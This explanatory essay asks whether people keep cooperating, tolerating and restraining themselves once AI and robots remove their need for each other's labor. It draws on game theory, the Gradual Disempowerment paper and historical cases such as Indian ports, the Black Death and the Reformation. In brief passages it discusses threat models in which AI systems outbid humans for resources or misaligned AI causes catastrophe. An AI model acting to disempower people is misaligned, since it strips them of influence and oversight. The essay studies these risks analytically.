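# What happens to cooperation between people once they no longer need each other's labor

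## Why might people cooperate less if they no longer needed each other's labor?

People in modern societies depend on one another's work. Farmers, nurses and engineers provide goods and services that other people use, and their taxes pay for the government. The government also needs people to serve as soldiers and to staff the courts, police stations and tax offices. In these relationships of mutual need, or interdependence, each side would lose something it values if the other withdrew. This may give powerful people a reason to restrain themselves, and since the 2010s a number of economists, historians and AI researchers have asked what would happen to that restraint if machines could do the work.

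People restrain rulers through their ability to withhold work, taxes and obedience. Workers can strike or move to another employer. Taxpayers can hide income or earn less. Soldiers can desert or refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay an order, leak it or decline to carry it out. They rarely have to do any of this, because a ruler who knows they could has reason to consider their interests beforehand.

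Tolerance, obedience to law by people strong enough to break it, and provision for others may all rest partly on such calculations. Tolerance means leaving people free to live by values one disapproves of, even though one could interfere. An employer who dislikes a religion still has a reason to leave its members alone if half the workforce belongs to it. A government obeys the law despite being strong enough to break it when it pays damages after losing in its own courts. A government may provide schools, hospitals, pensions and support for people who cannot earn because it is kind, but also because it wants healthy and skilled workers.

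The worry about AI can then take the form of a short argument:

1. The strong treat other people well partly because they gain from those people's work, or fear their resistance.
2. AI and robots could supply both the work and the force.
3. The strong would then lose that incentive.
4. Habits, moral values and law might not hold on their own.

"The strong" are those who could harm others at little risk to themselves, such as a government, a dominant company or a large majority. They gain from other people's work by getting a share of the surplus, which is the extra that two parties get by cooperating, compared with what they could get without each other. A party's outside option is what it gets if it stops dealing with its partner. A machine that can do a worker's job improves the employer's outside option but may not improve the worker's.

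A government could still have one reason to cooperate, gain or fear, after losing the other. If it replaced its workers but still relied on human soldiers, it would have to keep those soldiers and their families content. If it automated only its army, it would still live on its people's work and have to keep them productive. The full argument therefore depends on machines replacing both workers and soldiers. That would take artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the work people do at least as well as they can, and robots for the physical part. With both, a group might become self-sufficient, able to produce what it wants and defend itself without the work of outsiders.

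The effect of automation also depends on how much of the decent treatment people receive comes from others needing their labor. If the strong would treat people decently anyway, automation changes little. Losing a reason to help people doesn't create a reason to harm them, but help takes money and land, and a ruler who merely stops caring can leave people very badly off. Mutual need has never guaranteed good treatment either. Slaveholders needed slaves' labor and got it by force or threat instead of payment or agreement.

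As of late 2026, AI can do much of the work people do at a computer but far less of what they do with their hands. The model described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary software, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reported that robots passed a test of everyday hand skills after hundreds of human demonstrations. General-purpose models tested by Anthropic did real tasks when they supervised a trained robot controller, but mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly. Governments still rely on people to fight, police and administer.

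### How the worry took shape

The economist Noah Smith made the military half of the argument in 2014. In *Drones are about to upheave society in a way we haven't seen*, he predicted that "People Power" would become obsolete on the day robot armies cost less than human infantry. He reasoned that guns had made ordinary people formidable because people with guns are cheap and easy to train. Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society* returns to this argument. In remarks on the website Edge, the historian Yuval Noah Harari called the twentieth century the era of the masses, when everyone had value in the trenches and in the factory, and saw a good chance that most people would lose both their military and their economic value. According to the summary in The Philippine Star's *A frightening world of tomorrow* (2019), Harari concludes in his book *Homo Deus* that economic and political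 systems will stop attaching much value to humans.

In the 2021 essay *Is Democracy a Fad?*, Ben Garfinkel offered a mechanism borrowed from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. On their account, elites resist democracy because voters may take their wealth, and they give way when they fear the voters' policies less or a revolt more. Industrialization reduced the first fear and increased the second. Voters could easily divide up a landed aristocrat's estate, but a factory is harder to divide, its owner can threaten to build elsewhere, and tax-funded schools supply the owner with better workers. Meanwhile, crowds gathered in cities, and mass armies armed commoners, who could refuse conscription until they got concessions.

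Full automation would undo most of this. Strikes and draft resistance would lose their force, and machines might suppress protests better than people can. Garfinkel added that elites would also have more to lose, since a large class living on welfare payments might well demand radical redistribution, and redistribution would disrupt production less than it does now. Garfinkel would bet against democracy over the long run, but grants that the theory leaves many historical cases unexplained and ignores culture. The omission of culture is important, because if culture did much to spread democracy, it could also do much to preserve it.

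In December 2024 the essayist L Rudolf L extended the argument from democracy to every institution that holds power. Talent is hard to buy today because gifted people are rare, hard to recognize, and often committed to aims they wouldn't give up for any salary. An equally gifted AI system would have none of these drawbacks, since anyone with enough computers could run another copy. Capital now mainly complements labor by making each worker more valuable, but it would become a general substitute for labor.

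L Rudolf L accepted that governments might pay everyone an income from the proceeds of labor-replacing AI, and worried less about poverty than about what governments would have reason to do. In recent centuries, a state that wanted to compete with its rivals needed good schools, efficient markets and a prosperous middle class, which brought its interests close to those of its citizens. Even feudal lords had wanted peasants whose labor they could exploit. Rulers with labor-replacing AI might find most people irrelevant, and any care for them would then depend on benevolence, which L Rudolf L urged readers to secure while they still had leverage. The essay later contributed to a series on "the intelligence curse", a name that recalls the resource curse of oil states.

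A commenter called Noosphere89 replied that once AI can do all the work a society needs, people can found a society on their own values and have less reason to tolerate anyone else's. This was partly meant to explain why some people in the AI debate would rather see one group control the future than risk conflict among many. Noosphere89 added that people cooperate more readily when they have to keep dealing with each other, which AGI would make less necessary. L Rudolf L answered that much would depend on whether attack was easier than defense.

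Noosphere89's comment extends the worry beyond rulers and subjects to two groups of equal strength, neither governing the other, which could lose patience with each other once they stopped trading. This argument is weaker than the one about states because Noosphere89 gave no evidence that needing each other's work keeps such groups patient now.

### Gradual disempowerment

The fullest version of this argument about states came a month after L Rudolf L's essay, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each, without any sudden seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people keep institutions working in their interest both explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions cannot run without human labor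 and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit influence matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Kulveit and colleagues make their case about the state through three channels, the simplest of which is taxes. Most governments depend heavily on revenue from their citizens, so officials have a reason to promote education, innovation and skilled work. In the United States, about 60 percent of national output goes to pay for labor. Economists call this proportion the labor share, and it has stayed near that level for over a century. If AI systems came to produce most output, governments could fund themselves from the profits and would have less reason to invest in people. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil.

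A government cannot badly mistreat the part of the population from which it recruits its soldiers and police, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken both checks. They might also let a government find and stop unrest before it grew, which would remove revolution as a last resort.

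The remaining channel is the legal system. People write, interpret and enforce laws, using judgment at every stage. If AI systems drafted statutes and helped decide cases, people would have less room for that judgment, and the law might grow too complex for citizens to use without AI help. This is the least convincing of the three channels. An AI system that could explain the law to anyone who asked might make the courts easier to use, and a judge's discretion protects people for reasons other than a ruler's need for the judge's labor.

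Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks. Wages fall toward zero as a share of income, and people live on investments, redistribution or a basic income. Crime and petty corruption may fall too. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass and even to interpret existing law, and a government would face fewer consequences for cutting back civil liberties. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs inside a rich economy because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and the state treats its citizens as threats or nuisances.

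The milder case is more instructive here because provision survives while the other two things are in doubt. A government could feed and house everyone generously and still have little to fear from ignoring a court or banning a religion. Redistribution could even make matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that taxation used to give citizens leverage over the state, but when citizens live mainly on state payments, the state gains economic leverage over them.

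All of this is reasoning about incentives. Kulveit and colleagues published the conference version in July 2025 as a position paper, which is a paper that argues a case and need not report an experiment. Judging how strong the mechanisms are requires evidence from history and the social sciences.

### What might hold without labor

Perhaps cooperation never depended much on people needing each other's labor. People keep promises to strangers they will not meet again, and many would think it monstrous to let a neighbor starve, even one who could do no useful work. Voting power doesn't depend on labor either, since a retired teacher's ballot counts as much as a welder's. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, uses this last point to answer the fear of disempowerment, arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

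Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people could keep the vote while it decides less and less. This reply is partly persuasive, because a vote changes nothing unless officials and soldiers act on the result, and AI might replace them. But it assumes that someone will want to override the voters and will succeed. Politicians who owe their positions to elections and have always obeyed the results may not want to.

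Even if the owners of AI are generous, people who live on their gifts may be rich and still have no means of objecting when the givers disapprove of how they live. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats rule by a few AI oligarchs as unlikely and survivable. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has pledged a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate, and the post jokes that if AI wealth runs to whole galaxies, the worst case for everyone else is owning a moon. A little generosity does go a long way when output is vast, but this argument covers only people's material needs.

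Other critics doubt that people would remain passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes things worse and for showing societies sliding toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". People act on what they expect, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, so the prospect of advanced AI could set off movements and conflicts that change how people use it. This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline. It is weaker against the argument about leverage, which implies that opposition would work best early, while employers and governments still need the people who oppose them.

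In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett questioned whether losing relative power is bad, noting that the aristocracy lost influence to the industrial revolution and that people do not generally regret it. The comparison fits a group that keeps its property and legal rights as it declines, but the dispute is over whether the law would keep protecting people who had lost their leverage.

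The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that states would lose their incentive to serve citizens whose work has no value, but disagrees about who would lose power. Machines do not own themselves by default, so if wages vanish, income goes to the humans who own the capital. The reply argues that, if AI systems do what their owners intend, it is hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China, or the heads of the top AI companies, could lose control against their will, because they are few enough to coordinate and their own AI systems could warn them. It estimates that the disempowerment of all humans in that case is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong aims. Perhaps a few dozen people would then hold power over most others, whose work they no longer needed.

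## Why would needing someone's labor make it pay to treat them well?

Suppose a landowner promises to pay a farmhand after the harvest, and no court will enforce the promise. Once the grain is in the barn, the landowner could keep the wages, and the farmhand could only refuse to come back next year. Game theorists study such cases as repeated games, in which the same parties face the same choice repeatedly and can respond to what happened before.

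The landowner gains s in each season of cooperation and would get v, the outside option, in each season without the farmhand. Cheating brings a one-time extra gain of t. The landowner values next season at a fraction δ (delta) of this one. This fraction is between 0 and 1, and it is low for someone who is impatient or doubts there will be a next season.

If the landowner cheats, the farmhand never returns, and the landowner loses s − v in every later season. With δ = 0.8, a loss of 1 next season counts as 0.8 today, the same loss a season later counts as 0.64, and so on. The whole endless series adds up to δ/(1−δ), which is 4. The landowner therefore keeps the promise as long as

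δ/(1−δ) × (s − v) ≥ t

The left side is the future loss from cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives the same condition for any number of parties.

Let s be 10 and t be 20. If the landowner can earn nothing without the farmhand, v is 0 and the future loss from cheating is 4 × 10 = 40. This is more than 20, so the landowner does better by being honest. If a machine lets the landowner earn 6 per season alone, v is 6 and the future loss falls to 4 × (10 − 6) = 16. This is less than 20, so the landowner does better by cheating. The threshold is v = 5, where the loss equals the temptation.

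People can lose this kind of protection well before a machine can fully replace them. The machine in this example brings in only 6, compared with the farmhand's 10, yet the landowner gets 54 from cheating (30 this season and 24 later) and only 50 from honesty.

A machine that also made the farmhand more productive might do no harm. If it raised s to 11, the future loss would be 20 again and the landowner would keep the promise. So it matters whether machines complement human work or substitute for it. The farmhand could also ask for monthly wages, so that the landowner never owed enough to make cheating worthwhile, but someone who is easy to replace is in a poor position to ask.

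Coffee growing in Rwanda provides a test of the outside-option effect. Mills there give farmers loans and supplies before the harvest, farmers deliver coffee on credit during it, and mills help the farmers in other ways afterwards, all on promises that the law does not enforce. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2020), in *Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain*, surveyed mills and farmers about these promises and counted the competing mills nearby. Because mills might cluster for reasons that also affect trust, they isolated the effect of geography with an engineering model of where mills ought to be built.

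One more mill within ten kilometers lowered an index of these promises by 0.28 standard deviations. It also cut farmers' revenue by about 8 percent, because farmers who stopped selling to mills processed the coffee at home and got a lower price. Having more buyers left farmers worse off, apparently because mills could no longer count on them. Macchiavello and Morjaria also found that competition weakened promises by reducing the mills' profits, so the farmers' better alternatives explain only part of the result. These were also small farmers choosing among partners, which is a less extreme case than a strong party that can do without partners altogether.

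### Many possible bargains

The landowner's condition determines when one particular arrangement can last. The folk theorem is more general. Roughly speaking, if people can all see what the others do and give enough weight to the future, they can keep up any pattern of behavior that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on them. If someone departs from the pattern, the others punish them for long enough that they lose more than they gained.

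Nobody can tell from the theorem which of these patterns will occur. Say the landowner and the farmhand produce 20 per season together and would get nothing apart. If both are patient enough, an even split can last, but so can one that gives the landowner 19 and the farmhand 1, because each would still lose by ending it. They may also never start to cooperate, because neither gains by offering to deal if the other refuses. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, showed that almost any behavior over a limited period is consistent with everyone acting rationally.

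In a large society, millions of people would somehow have to settle on the same pattern. Wolitzky calls this difficulty the "missing choreographer" problem, a term from the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis. Mutual need can therefore make decent treatment possible, but custom, bargaining power and luck help decide whether people get it.

An arrangement cannot last if it gives either party less than they could earn alone. Say a landowner and a farmhand earn 20 together. If a machine lets the landowner earn 6 without the farmhand, the farmhand's share can't be more than 14. If the machine lets the landowner earn the full 20 alone, they have nothing left to bargain over.

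The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation canals without a government or private owner in charge. Noosphere89 suggested that Ostrom's observations follow from the folk theorem, and that her solutions would therefore work less well after AGI, when people would have less need to keep dealing with each other.

The claim about the theorem is too strong, because the theorem is equally consistent with villagers fishing a lake empty. The claim about AGI is right for relationships that exist for work and trade. But the two villages have to deal with each other because they share a lake, and they would still share it if machines did all the fishing. AGI would end that dependence only if it gave one village a replacement for the lake or the means to drive the other village away.

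### Trading or seizing

Unlike the landowner, a party that can drive others away can take what they own instead of bargaining for it. The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney modeled this choice in 1994 to explain why European settlers sometimes bargained with Native Americans over land and sometimes fought them.

In a simple version, trade with a neighboring people brings a gain of g per period. If the discount factor δ is 0.8, trading forever, starting now, is worth 5g. A group that seizes its neighbors' land gains property worth 60, but it loses c in lives and money and ends the trade.

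| Gain from trade per period (g) | Cost of seizing (c) | Value of trading (5g) | Value of seizing (60 − c) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 50 | 30 | Trade |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 30 | Seize |
| 2 | 55 | 10 | 5 | Trade |

Neighbors whose trade is worth 10 per period are safe even though they are fairly easy to defeat. If their trade is worth only 2, they lose their land unless fighting them would cost 55. Either usefulness or the power to resist can therefore be enough to protect people.

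Valuable trade and a high cost of seizing can each partly make up for a lack of the other, because seizing is worth more than trading only when 5g + c is less than 60. But one of them alone may not be enough. If automated weapons cut the cost of seizing to 5, seizing would be worth 55, which is more than trade with even the neighbors whose trade is worth 50. A government that still needed its people's work after automating its army might therefore treat them worse than before.

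The model covers only the taking of property. It leaves out people who own nothing worth taking, whom the strong may neglect. It also omits forced labor, where needing someone's work is a reason to coerce them.

The North American record roughly fits the model. According to the summary of Anderson and McChesney's work in Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade*, treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830, but warfare became the usual way of settling disputes as the frontier moved west. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* links this change to the standing army the United States established during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias.

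A standing army would have made seizure easier for the settlers. But warfare seems to have begun spreading before the army existed, and the settler population was growing throughout the period. The number of treaties is also a crude measure of peaceful exchange, since a tribe might sign a treaty because it expected to lose a war.

Instead of trading with people or seizing everything they have, rulers can take part of what people produce each year. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) compares roving bandits, who plunder a place and leave, with a "stationary bandit," who stays and taxes the same victims. The stationary bandit leaves people enough to make work worthwhile, stops others from robbing or killing them, and provides public goods that increase taxable income. If he collects a third of any rise in income, he profits from spending more on these goods until the last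 dollar spent adds only three dollars to the country's income.

He also raises taxes until raising them further would bring in less money. Olson likens him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. The comparison illustrates well what need alone provides, because the rancher looks after the cattle for what he can get out of them.

The arrangement also depends on how long the ruler expects to stay in power. Suppose a farm is worth 60 and yields 10 a year in taxes. A ruler who expects to last twenty years gains more by taxing it, while one who expects to fall in four years gains more by confiscating it. Expecting to fall soon corresponds to a low δ in the landowner example.

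Governments that host foreign oil companies face a similar choice between taxing the companies and seizing their assets. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, studied nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2006 and found them more likely when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. In a VoxEU column about an earlier version, which covered 73 cases, they explained that a high price can make the immediate gain from nationalizing too large compared with future revenue.

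The foreign oil companies generally ran the fields more efficiently than the state could, but this was sometimes not enough to protect them from seizure. Checks on the government helped, and even within a single country, seizures were more likely when those checks were weaker. Oil companies are unlike ordinary people in many ways, but the finding suggests that institutions can restrain the strong when the short-term gains from cheating are large.

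### Other people's opinions, and one's own

Cheating a worker may also hurt the landowner's reputation with others. In the example with the machine, cheating brought in 20 and cost 16 in future seasons. If it also made other workers and suppliers more wary, at a cost of 1 per season, the future loss would rise by 4 to 20, just enough for the landowner to keep the promise.

Online markets rely on this effect. Buyers and sellers on eBay often deal with each other only once, and courts rarely get involved, but a cheated buyer can leave a bad rating for later customers to see. Wolitzky reports that many studies document how well such ratings work. They work less well when the rater fears retaliation. In 2006 and 2007, eBay sellers often answered a bad rating with one of their own, and in 2008 eBay switched to rating only sellers. A worker who depends on an employer's reference has a similar reason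 to keep quiet about bad treatment.

A cheater can also lose things other than labor, such as friendships. In two shantytowns in Lima, the time people spent together helped predict who borrowed money from whom. This fits a model in which a borrower who fails to repay loses the friends who vouched for the loan.

Reputation matters only to someone who wants something from the people who hear about it. A group that could produce everything it wanted would lose little by cheating in trade, even if it cheated every partner. It might care more about its reputation if there were several such groups and each wanted the others to believe its promises of peace. Even then, this would protect powerless people only if the other groups took its treatment of the powerless as a sign of how it would treat other groups.

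Concern for others deters cheating even when nobody is watching. If cheating the farmhand would trouble the landowner as much as losing 4, the net temptation to cheat falls from 20 to 16, and the landowner keeps the promise even after getting the machine. The calculation requires only that the landowner cares about the farmhand. It does not depend on whether people owe justice to those who can neither help nor hurt them, a question philosophers from David Hume to David Gauthier have asked.

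Concern and fear are hard to tell apart by watching how people behave. An experiment in Kampala, Uganda, which Wolitzky describes, separated them with the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. People were as generous to other ethnic groups as to their own when the recipient could not see who was giving, but gave substantially more to members of their own group when the recipient could.

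James Habyarimana and colleagues, who ran the experiment, took the extra generosity as a sign that people fear punishment from within their own group. This is a reasonable explanation, though people may also want to look good to neighbors who could never punish them. Fear of punishment also doesn't explain anything they gave anonymously. And the stakes were far smaller than in a ruler's decision whether to support millions of people.

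### Expecting to need people less

Uncertainty can help the weaker party. If the landowner's machine breaks down and produces nothing in one season out of four, it brings in 4.5 per season on average. Losing the farmhand would then cost 4 × 5.5 = 22, so honesty pays again. An employer who doubts that an AI system will work in unusual conditions has the same reason to stay on good terms with people who could step in, though that reason weakens as the system proves reliable.

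The prospect of a better machine has the opposite effect, even before the machine exists. Suppose the landowner has no machine yet, but each season there is a one-in-five chance that one will arrive that can do everything the farmhand does. Once it arrives, the landowner will earn 10 per season with or without the farmhand, so cheating lowers the landowner's future earnings only in the seasons before then. The chance that next season is still one of them is 0.8, and multiplying this by δ gives a weight of 0.64. The future loss from cheating falls from 40 to about 18, which makes it profitable to cheat now, even though the farmhand's work is as valuable as ever.

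The same reasoning applies to promises a government or company might make today about how it will treat people after AGI. If people's labor has no value by then, they cannot punish a broken promise by refusing to work. Such promises would need some other support, such as laws that officials still obey or property that people can still defend.

### Groups with divided interests

So far each side has acted like one person, but countries and workforces contain people with different interests. Suppose the community in the table has 100 members and its neighbors' trade is worth 10 per period. The community as a whole would get 50 from trade and 30 from war. Suppose all 100 members share the gains from trade and the losses from fighting equally, but only 10 of them would get the seized land. Each of those 10 would gain 5.7 from war and only 0.5 from trade. Each of the other 90 would be worse off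 by 0.8 under war than under trade, which may be too little to make anyone organize against the war.

Candela and Geloso (2020), in *Trade or raid*, used this argument to explain the unusual peace between the Mi'kmaq and the Acadians, French settlers around the Bay of Fundy in what is now eastern Canada. The two peoples lived peacefully beside each other for more than a century, until 1755, although much of the land was good for farming. Neither had a state that could force others to pay for a war, and both made decisions largely by consensus, so a few families who wanted land could not pull everyone else into a fight. In Quebec, settlers could pass the cost of war on to taxpayers across the French empire. In 1665, when the colony had 3,215 people, France sent 1,200 soldiers, who fought the Mohawks.

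Gains from trade cannot explain the difference, because settlers and Native Americans fought in Quebec, New England and New York despite a much larger fur trade than Acadia's, as a note in *Trade or raid* points out. The Acadians may also have had less to fight over, because they made much of their farmland by diking tidal marshes. A single case can't show how much each of these things mattered. But the end of the peace fits the argument. Massachusetts pushed for the deportation of the Acadians in 1755, and the British government ended up paying for it despite having explicitly disapproved.

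Divided interests also weaken the people whose labor the strong need. A farm's only hand can put pressure on the farmer by leaving, but an employer with a thousand workers hardly notices a single resignation, so the workers have to act together. Olson observes that in a society of a million people, someone who helps provide a public good bears the full burden of helping but gets about a millionth of the benefit. People deciding whether to join a strike or a tax revolt face the same problem, so a ruler who needs people's labor in general has little reason to fear any one of them.

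Groups cooperate better when they can see what each member does and reward or punish that member individually. A union that knows who crossed the picket line, for example, can put pressure on that worker. Wolitzky shows that in a large group, rewards and punishments that apply to everyone together give almost no incentive to cooperate, except to implausibly patient people.

Such pressure may be harder to apply across ethnic lines. In rural western Kenya, Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty found that school committees in ethnically mixed areas put less pressure on parents who were behind on fees, and that schools there had less money. A workforce divided by ethnicity or religion may likewise find it harder to use its labor as leverage.

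## Do groups that depend on each other's work tolerate each other more?

Ethnic and religious divisions might soften when each group needs the other's work. Researchers can test this by checking whether attacks on minorities were less common in towns that needed their work more, since chroniclers and newspapers recorded where attacks happened.

Riots and expulsions are a crude measure of tolerance, since a town without either may still stop a minority from worshipping freely. But when people let a mob drive out their neighbors, that is clear evidence of intolerance.

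### A trade that others could not copy

From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims dominated trade across the Indian Ocean. The world's largest textile market accompanied the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, and non-Muslims could not enter the city. Hindu merchants could take over a land route stage by stage, but they could not seize or replicate this overseas network. Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, investigated whether this made South Asia's medieval ports more peaceful than other towns.

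Jha's theory concerns locals and outsiders, who can more easily move away. If both do the same work, a strong local who attacks an outsider can take the outsider's property and scare off a competitor. If the outsiders supply something the locals cannot, scaring them off makes it scarce and expensive. This protects outsiders only as long as their service is hard to copy or steal. Outsiders are also safer if locals get a share of the gains, because an outsider with a monopoly may become rich enough to be worth robbing. In the ports, any Muslim could enter the trade by following the pilgrims' routes, and competition among Muslims kept their prices down.

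Zayn-ud-din al-Malibari, a Muslim cleric writing in 1528, found it remarkable how well the Hindu rulers of India's southwestern ports treated Muslims, who were less than a tenth of the population. The rulers and their troops "paid much regard to their prejudices and customs". Farther north, an Afghan army had sacked the great Hindu temple at Somnath in 1026, but by 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple were granting land to a Muslim trader to settle in the neighboring port.

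Jha compared 59 former medieval ports with 476 other towns between 1850 and 1950, long after European competition had ended Muslim dominance at sea. About 10 percent of the ports had at least one Hindu-Muslim riot in that period, compared with about 42 percent of the other towns. After adjusting for geography, Jha found about a fifth as many riots in the ports as in similar towns. The ports were also poorer and more religiously mixed, both of which are usually associated with more violence.

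Muslim traders might have picked places where people were already peaceful. Jha tested this by comparing towns with and without natural harbors on the medieval coastline, since harbors should have attracted ships regardless of how peaceful the locals were. The results again linked medieval trade to fewer riots but were imprecise, especially on whether a town had any riot at all.

Other comparisons are more persuasive. The thirteen ports that had silted up by 1901 were about as peaceful as the rest, so continuing trade does not explain the pattern. Ports of the colonial era were no calmer than other towns. Towns on inland trade routes, where Hindus could do what Muslim traders did, had somewhat more riots. So did towns with a Mughal mint, where Hindu and Muslim craftsmen probably competed for the court's custom. Trade apparently brought peace only where each group did something the other couldn't.

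The peace also outlasted the need that had produced it. Between 1950 and 1995, long after the Muslim advantage had disappeared, the former ports had fewer than half as many riots as similar towns. Jha attributes this to organizations and customs that developed around the trade. Hindu and Muslim merchants organized joint petitions and boycotts when a powerful person threatened either group, and Muslim traders paid for public works. These arrangements made the most difference where politicians had little electoral reason to protect minorities.

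In the port of Surat, for example, many Muslims belong to the Bohras, a trading community with its own religious administration. The Bohras pay for clinics that also treat non-Bohras, and many keep shops in trades that caste Hindus have traditionally avoided. Ahmadabad, less than 140 miles away, has a similar proportion of Muslims but grew up around a Muslim court instead of a port. During the riots of 2002, Ahmadabad had 24 days of violence that killed more than 324 people, while a newspaper called Surat an "oasis of peace".

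The Bohras' experience is encouraging because it suggests that tolerance can survive the loss of one trade. But they found new work that their neighbors wanted after the old trade declined, and losing one trade is a much smaller loss than losing all the work a group could do. The organizations also had several centuries to develop.

### Which towns persecuted Jews during the Black Death

The plague that reached Sicily in October 1347 killed about 40 percent of Europe's population within five years. A rumor spread that Jews had caused it by poisoning wells, and interrogators tortured Jews into confessing. *Negative Shocks and Mass Persecutions* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2017) covers 124 towns that had a Jewish community and a known death rate. About half of these towns killed or expelled Jews during the plague.

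During the Black Death, towns with higher death rates were less likely to persecute Jews. Jedwab and colleagues suggest that a devastated town needed its Jewish residents more to recover. At the same death rate, persecution was less likely where Jews lent money or provided services to merchants. In the following centuries, towns that had persecuted Jews grew more slowly than those that had not.

The death rates are useful evidence because they depended heavily on chance, such as which ship an infected rat boarded. Venice lost about 60 percent of its people and Milan about 15 percent. Jedwab and colleagues also compared towns by how early the plague arrived and how well connected they were to Messina, the Sicilian port where it landed, and got the same result. Some of the death rates are rough. For example, Jedwab and colleagues entered 80 percent when a chronicler wrote only that the plague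 had "decimated" a town.

More deaths could also have prevented persecution by leaving the survivors too disorganized to attack anyone, or by showing them that Jews died of the same disease, so that they stopped believing the rumor. Neither possibility explains why Jews who lent money or served merchants were safer, so that finding matters more here. Unlike plague deaths, however, Jewish occupations were not a matter of chance, and towns where Jews worked as lenders may have differed in other ways.

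A high death rate from the plague protected Jews less in towns near the sites of earlier ritual murder accusations, and in towns that the plague first reached around Easter, when Christians were inclined to blame Jews for the death of Jesus. The need for Jews' work seems to have restrained religious hatred in some towns without removing it.

### When Protestants began to lend money

The closest historical case of a minority's work becoming replaceable is Germany after the Reformation. The medieval Church forbade Christians to lend at interest, but in 1215 a Church council barred Jews only from charging too much. Guilds had pushed Jews out of many other trades, and Jewish men were far more likely than Christians to be able to read and calculate. Moneylending became their main occupation. They never had a complete monopoly, because there were also Italian lenders in the Rhineland and many Christians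 lent secretly.

In 1517 Martin Luther began the Reformation, which split Germany into Protestant and Catholic territories. Luther condemned interest in his pamphlets but accepted it in his advice to princes, and the reformer John Calvin openly defended it. Catholic authorities opposed it, and in the catechism of the Council of Trent lending at interest was likened to murder. Jewish lenders therefore faced new competitors in Protestant areas but kept their special position in Catholic ones.

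Becker and Pascali (2018), in *Religion, Division of Labor and Conflict*, recorded whether each of 1,298 German cities killed or expelled Jews, both of which they called pogroms, in each century between 1300 and 1700. They then compared the change in pogroms in Protestant cities after the Reformation with the change in Catholic ones. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any lasting difference between cities and of any trend they all shared.

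After the Reformation, the likelihood of a pogrom in a given century rose by 5.2 percentage points in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones. This is a large effect compared with the average of 13 percent over the whole period, although the margin of error runs from under 2 points to almost 9. The two groups of cities had not been diverging before the Reformation, and schools, wars and city size did not explain the change.

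Becker and Pascali found almost no shift between Protestant and Catholic cities that had no record of Jewish moneylending before 1500. The shift was about 13 points larger in cities where Jews had been lenders. It was also larger in trading cities, where merchants would have needed more credit. General Protestant hostility could have produced the same overall number, but it would not easily explain these differences between cities.

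In cities that had Jewish lenders and lived mainly from trade, the likelihood of a pogrom per century rose from about 30 to 40 percent if the city became Protestant and fell from about 40 to 10 percent if it stayed Catholic. Most of the gap therefore came from Catholic cities becoming safer for Jews. Pogroms were declining in Germany as a whole, but apparently not in the Protestant cities that no longer needed Jewish lenders.

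Luther's hostility to Jews is a rival explanation. In *On the Jews and Their Lies* (1543), he urged rulers to burn synagogues, ban Jewish moneylending and finally expel the Jews. Becker and Pascali reply that a call to expel all Jews should have affected them in every Protestant city, whatever their work. They also compared areas with Lutheran and Calvinist rulers. Calvin wrote little about contemporary Jews but was more accepting of moneylending than Luther, and the shift was generally larger under Calvinist rulers. That fits the economic explanation, but the difference was rarely statistically significant, and the subjects of Calvinist rulers often remained Lutheran.

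Attitudes changed as well as behavior. Becker and Pascali trained a program on the titles of known anti-Jewish books and used it to sort more than 88,000 books printed in German cities between 1450 and 1600. After the Reformation, the proportion of anti-Jewish titles in Protestant cities rose by about 0.3 percentage points relative to Catholic cities, which is small in absolute terms but about as large as the average proportion. The change was again concentrated in cities with a history of Jewish lending, though that comparison covers only 91 cities.

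Protestant hostility toward Jews outlasted its economic cause, much as the peace in India's ports had outlasted its own. Catholics could also lend at interest by the 1890s, yet in the 1898 election antisemitic parties were still about 25 percentage points more likely to run in entirely Protestant counties of Prussia than in entirely Catholic ones.

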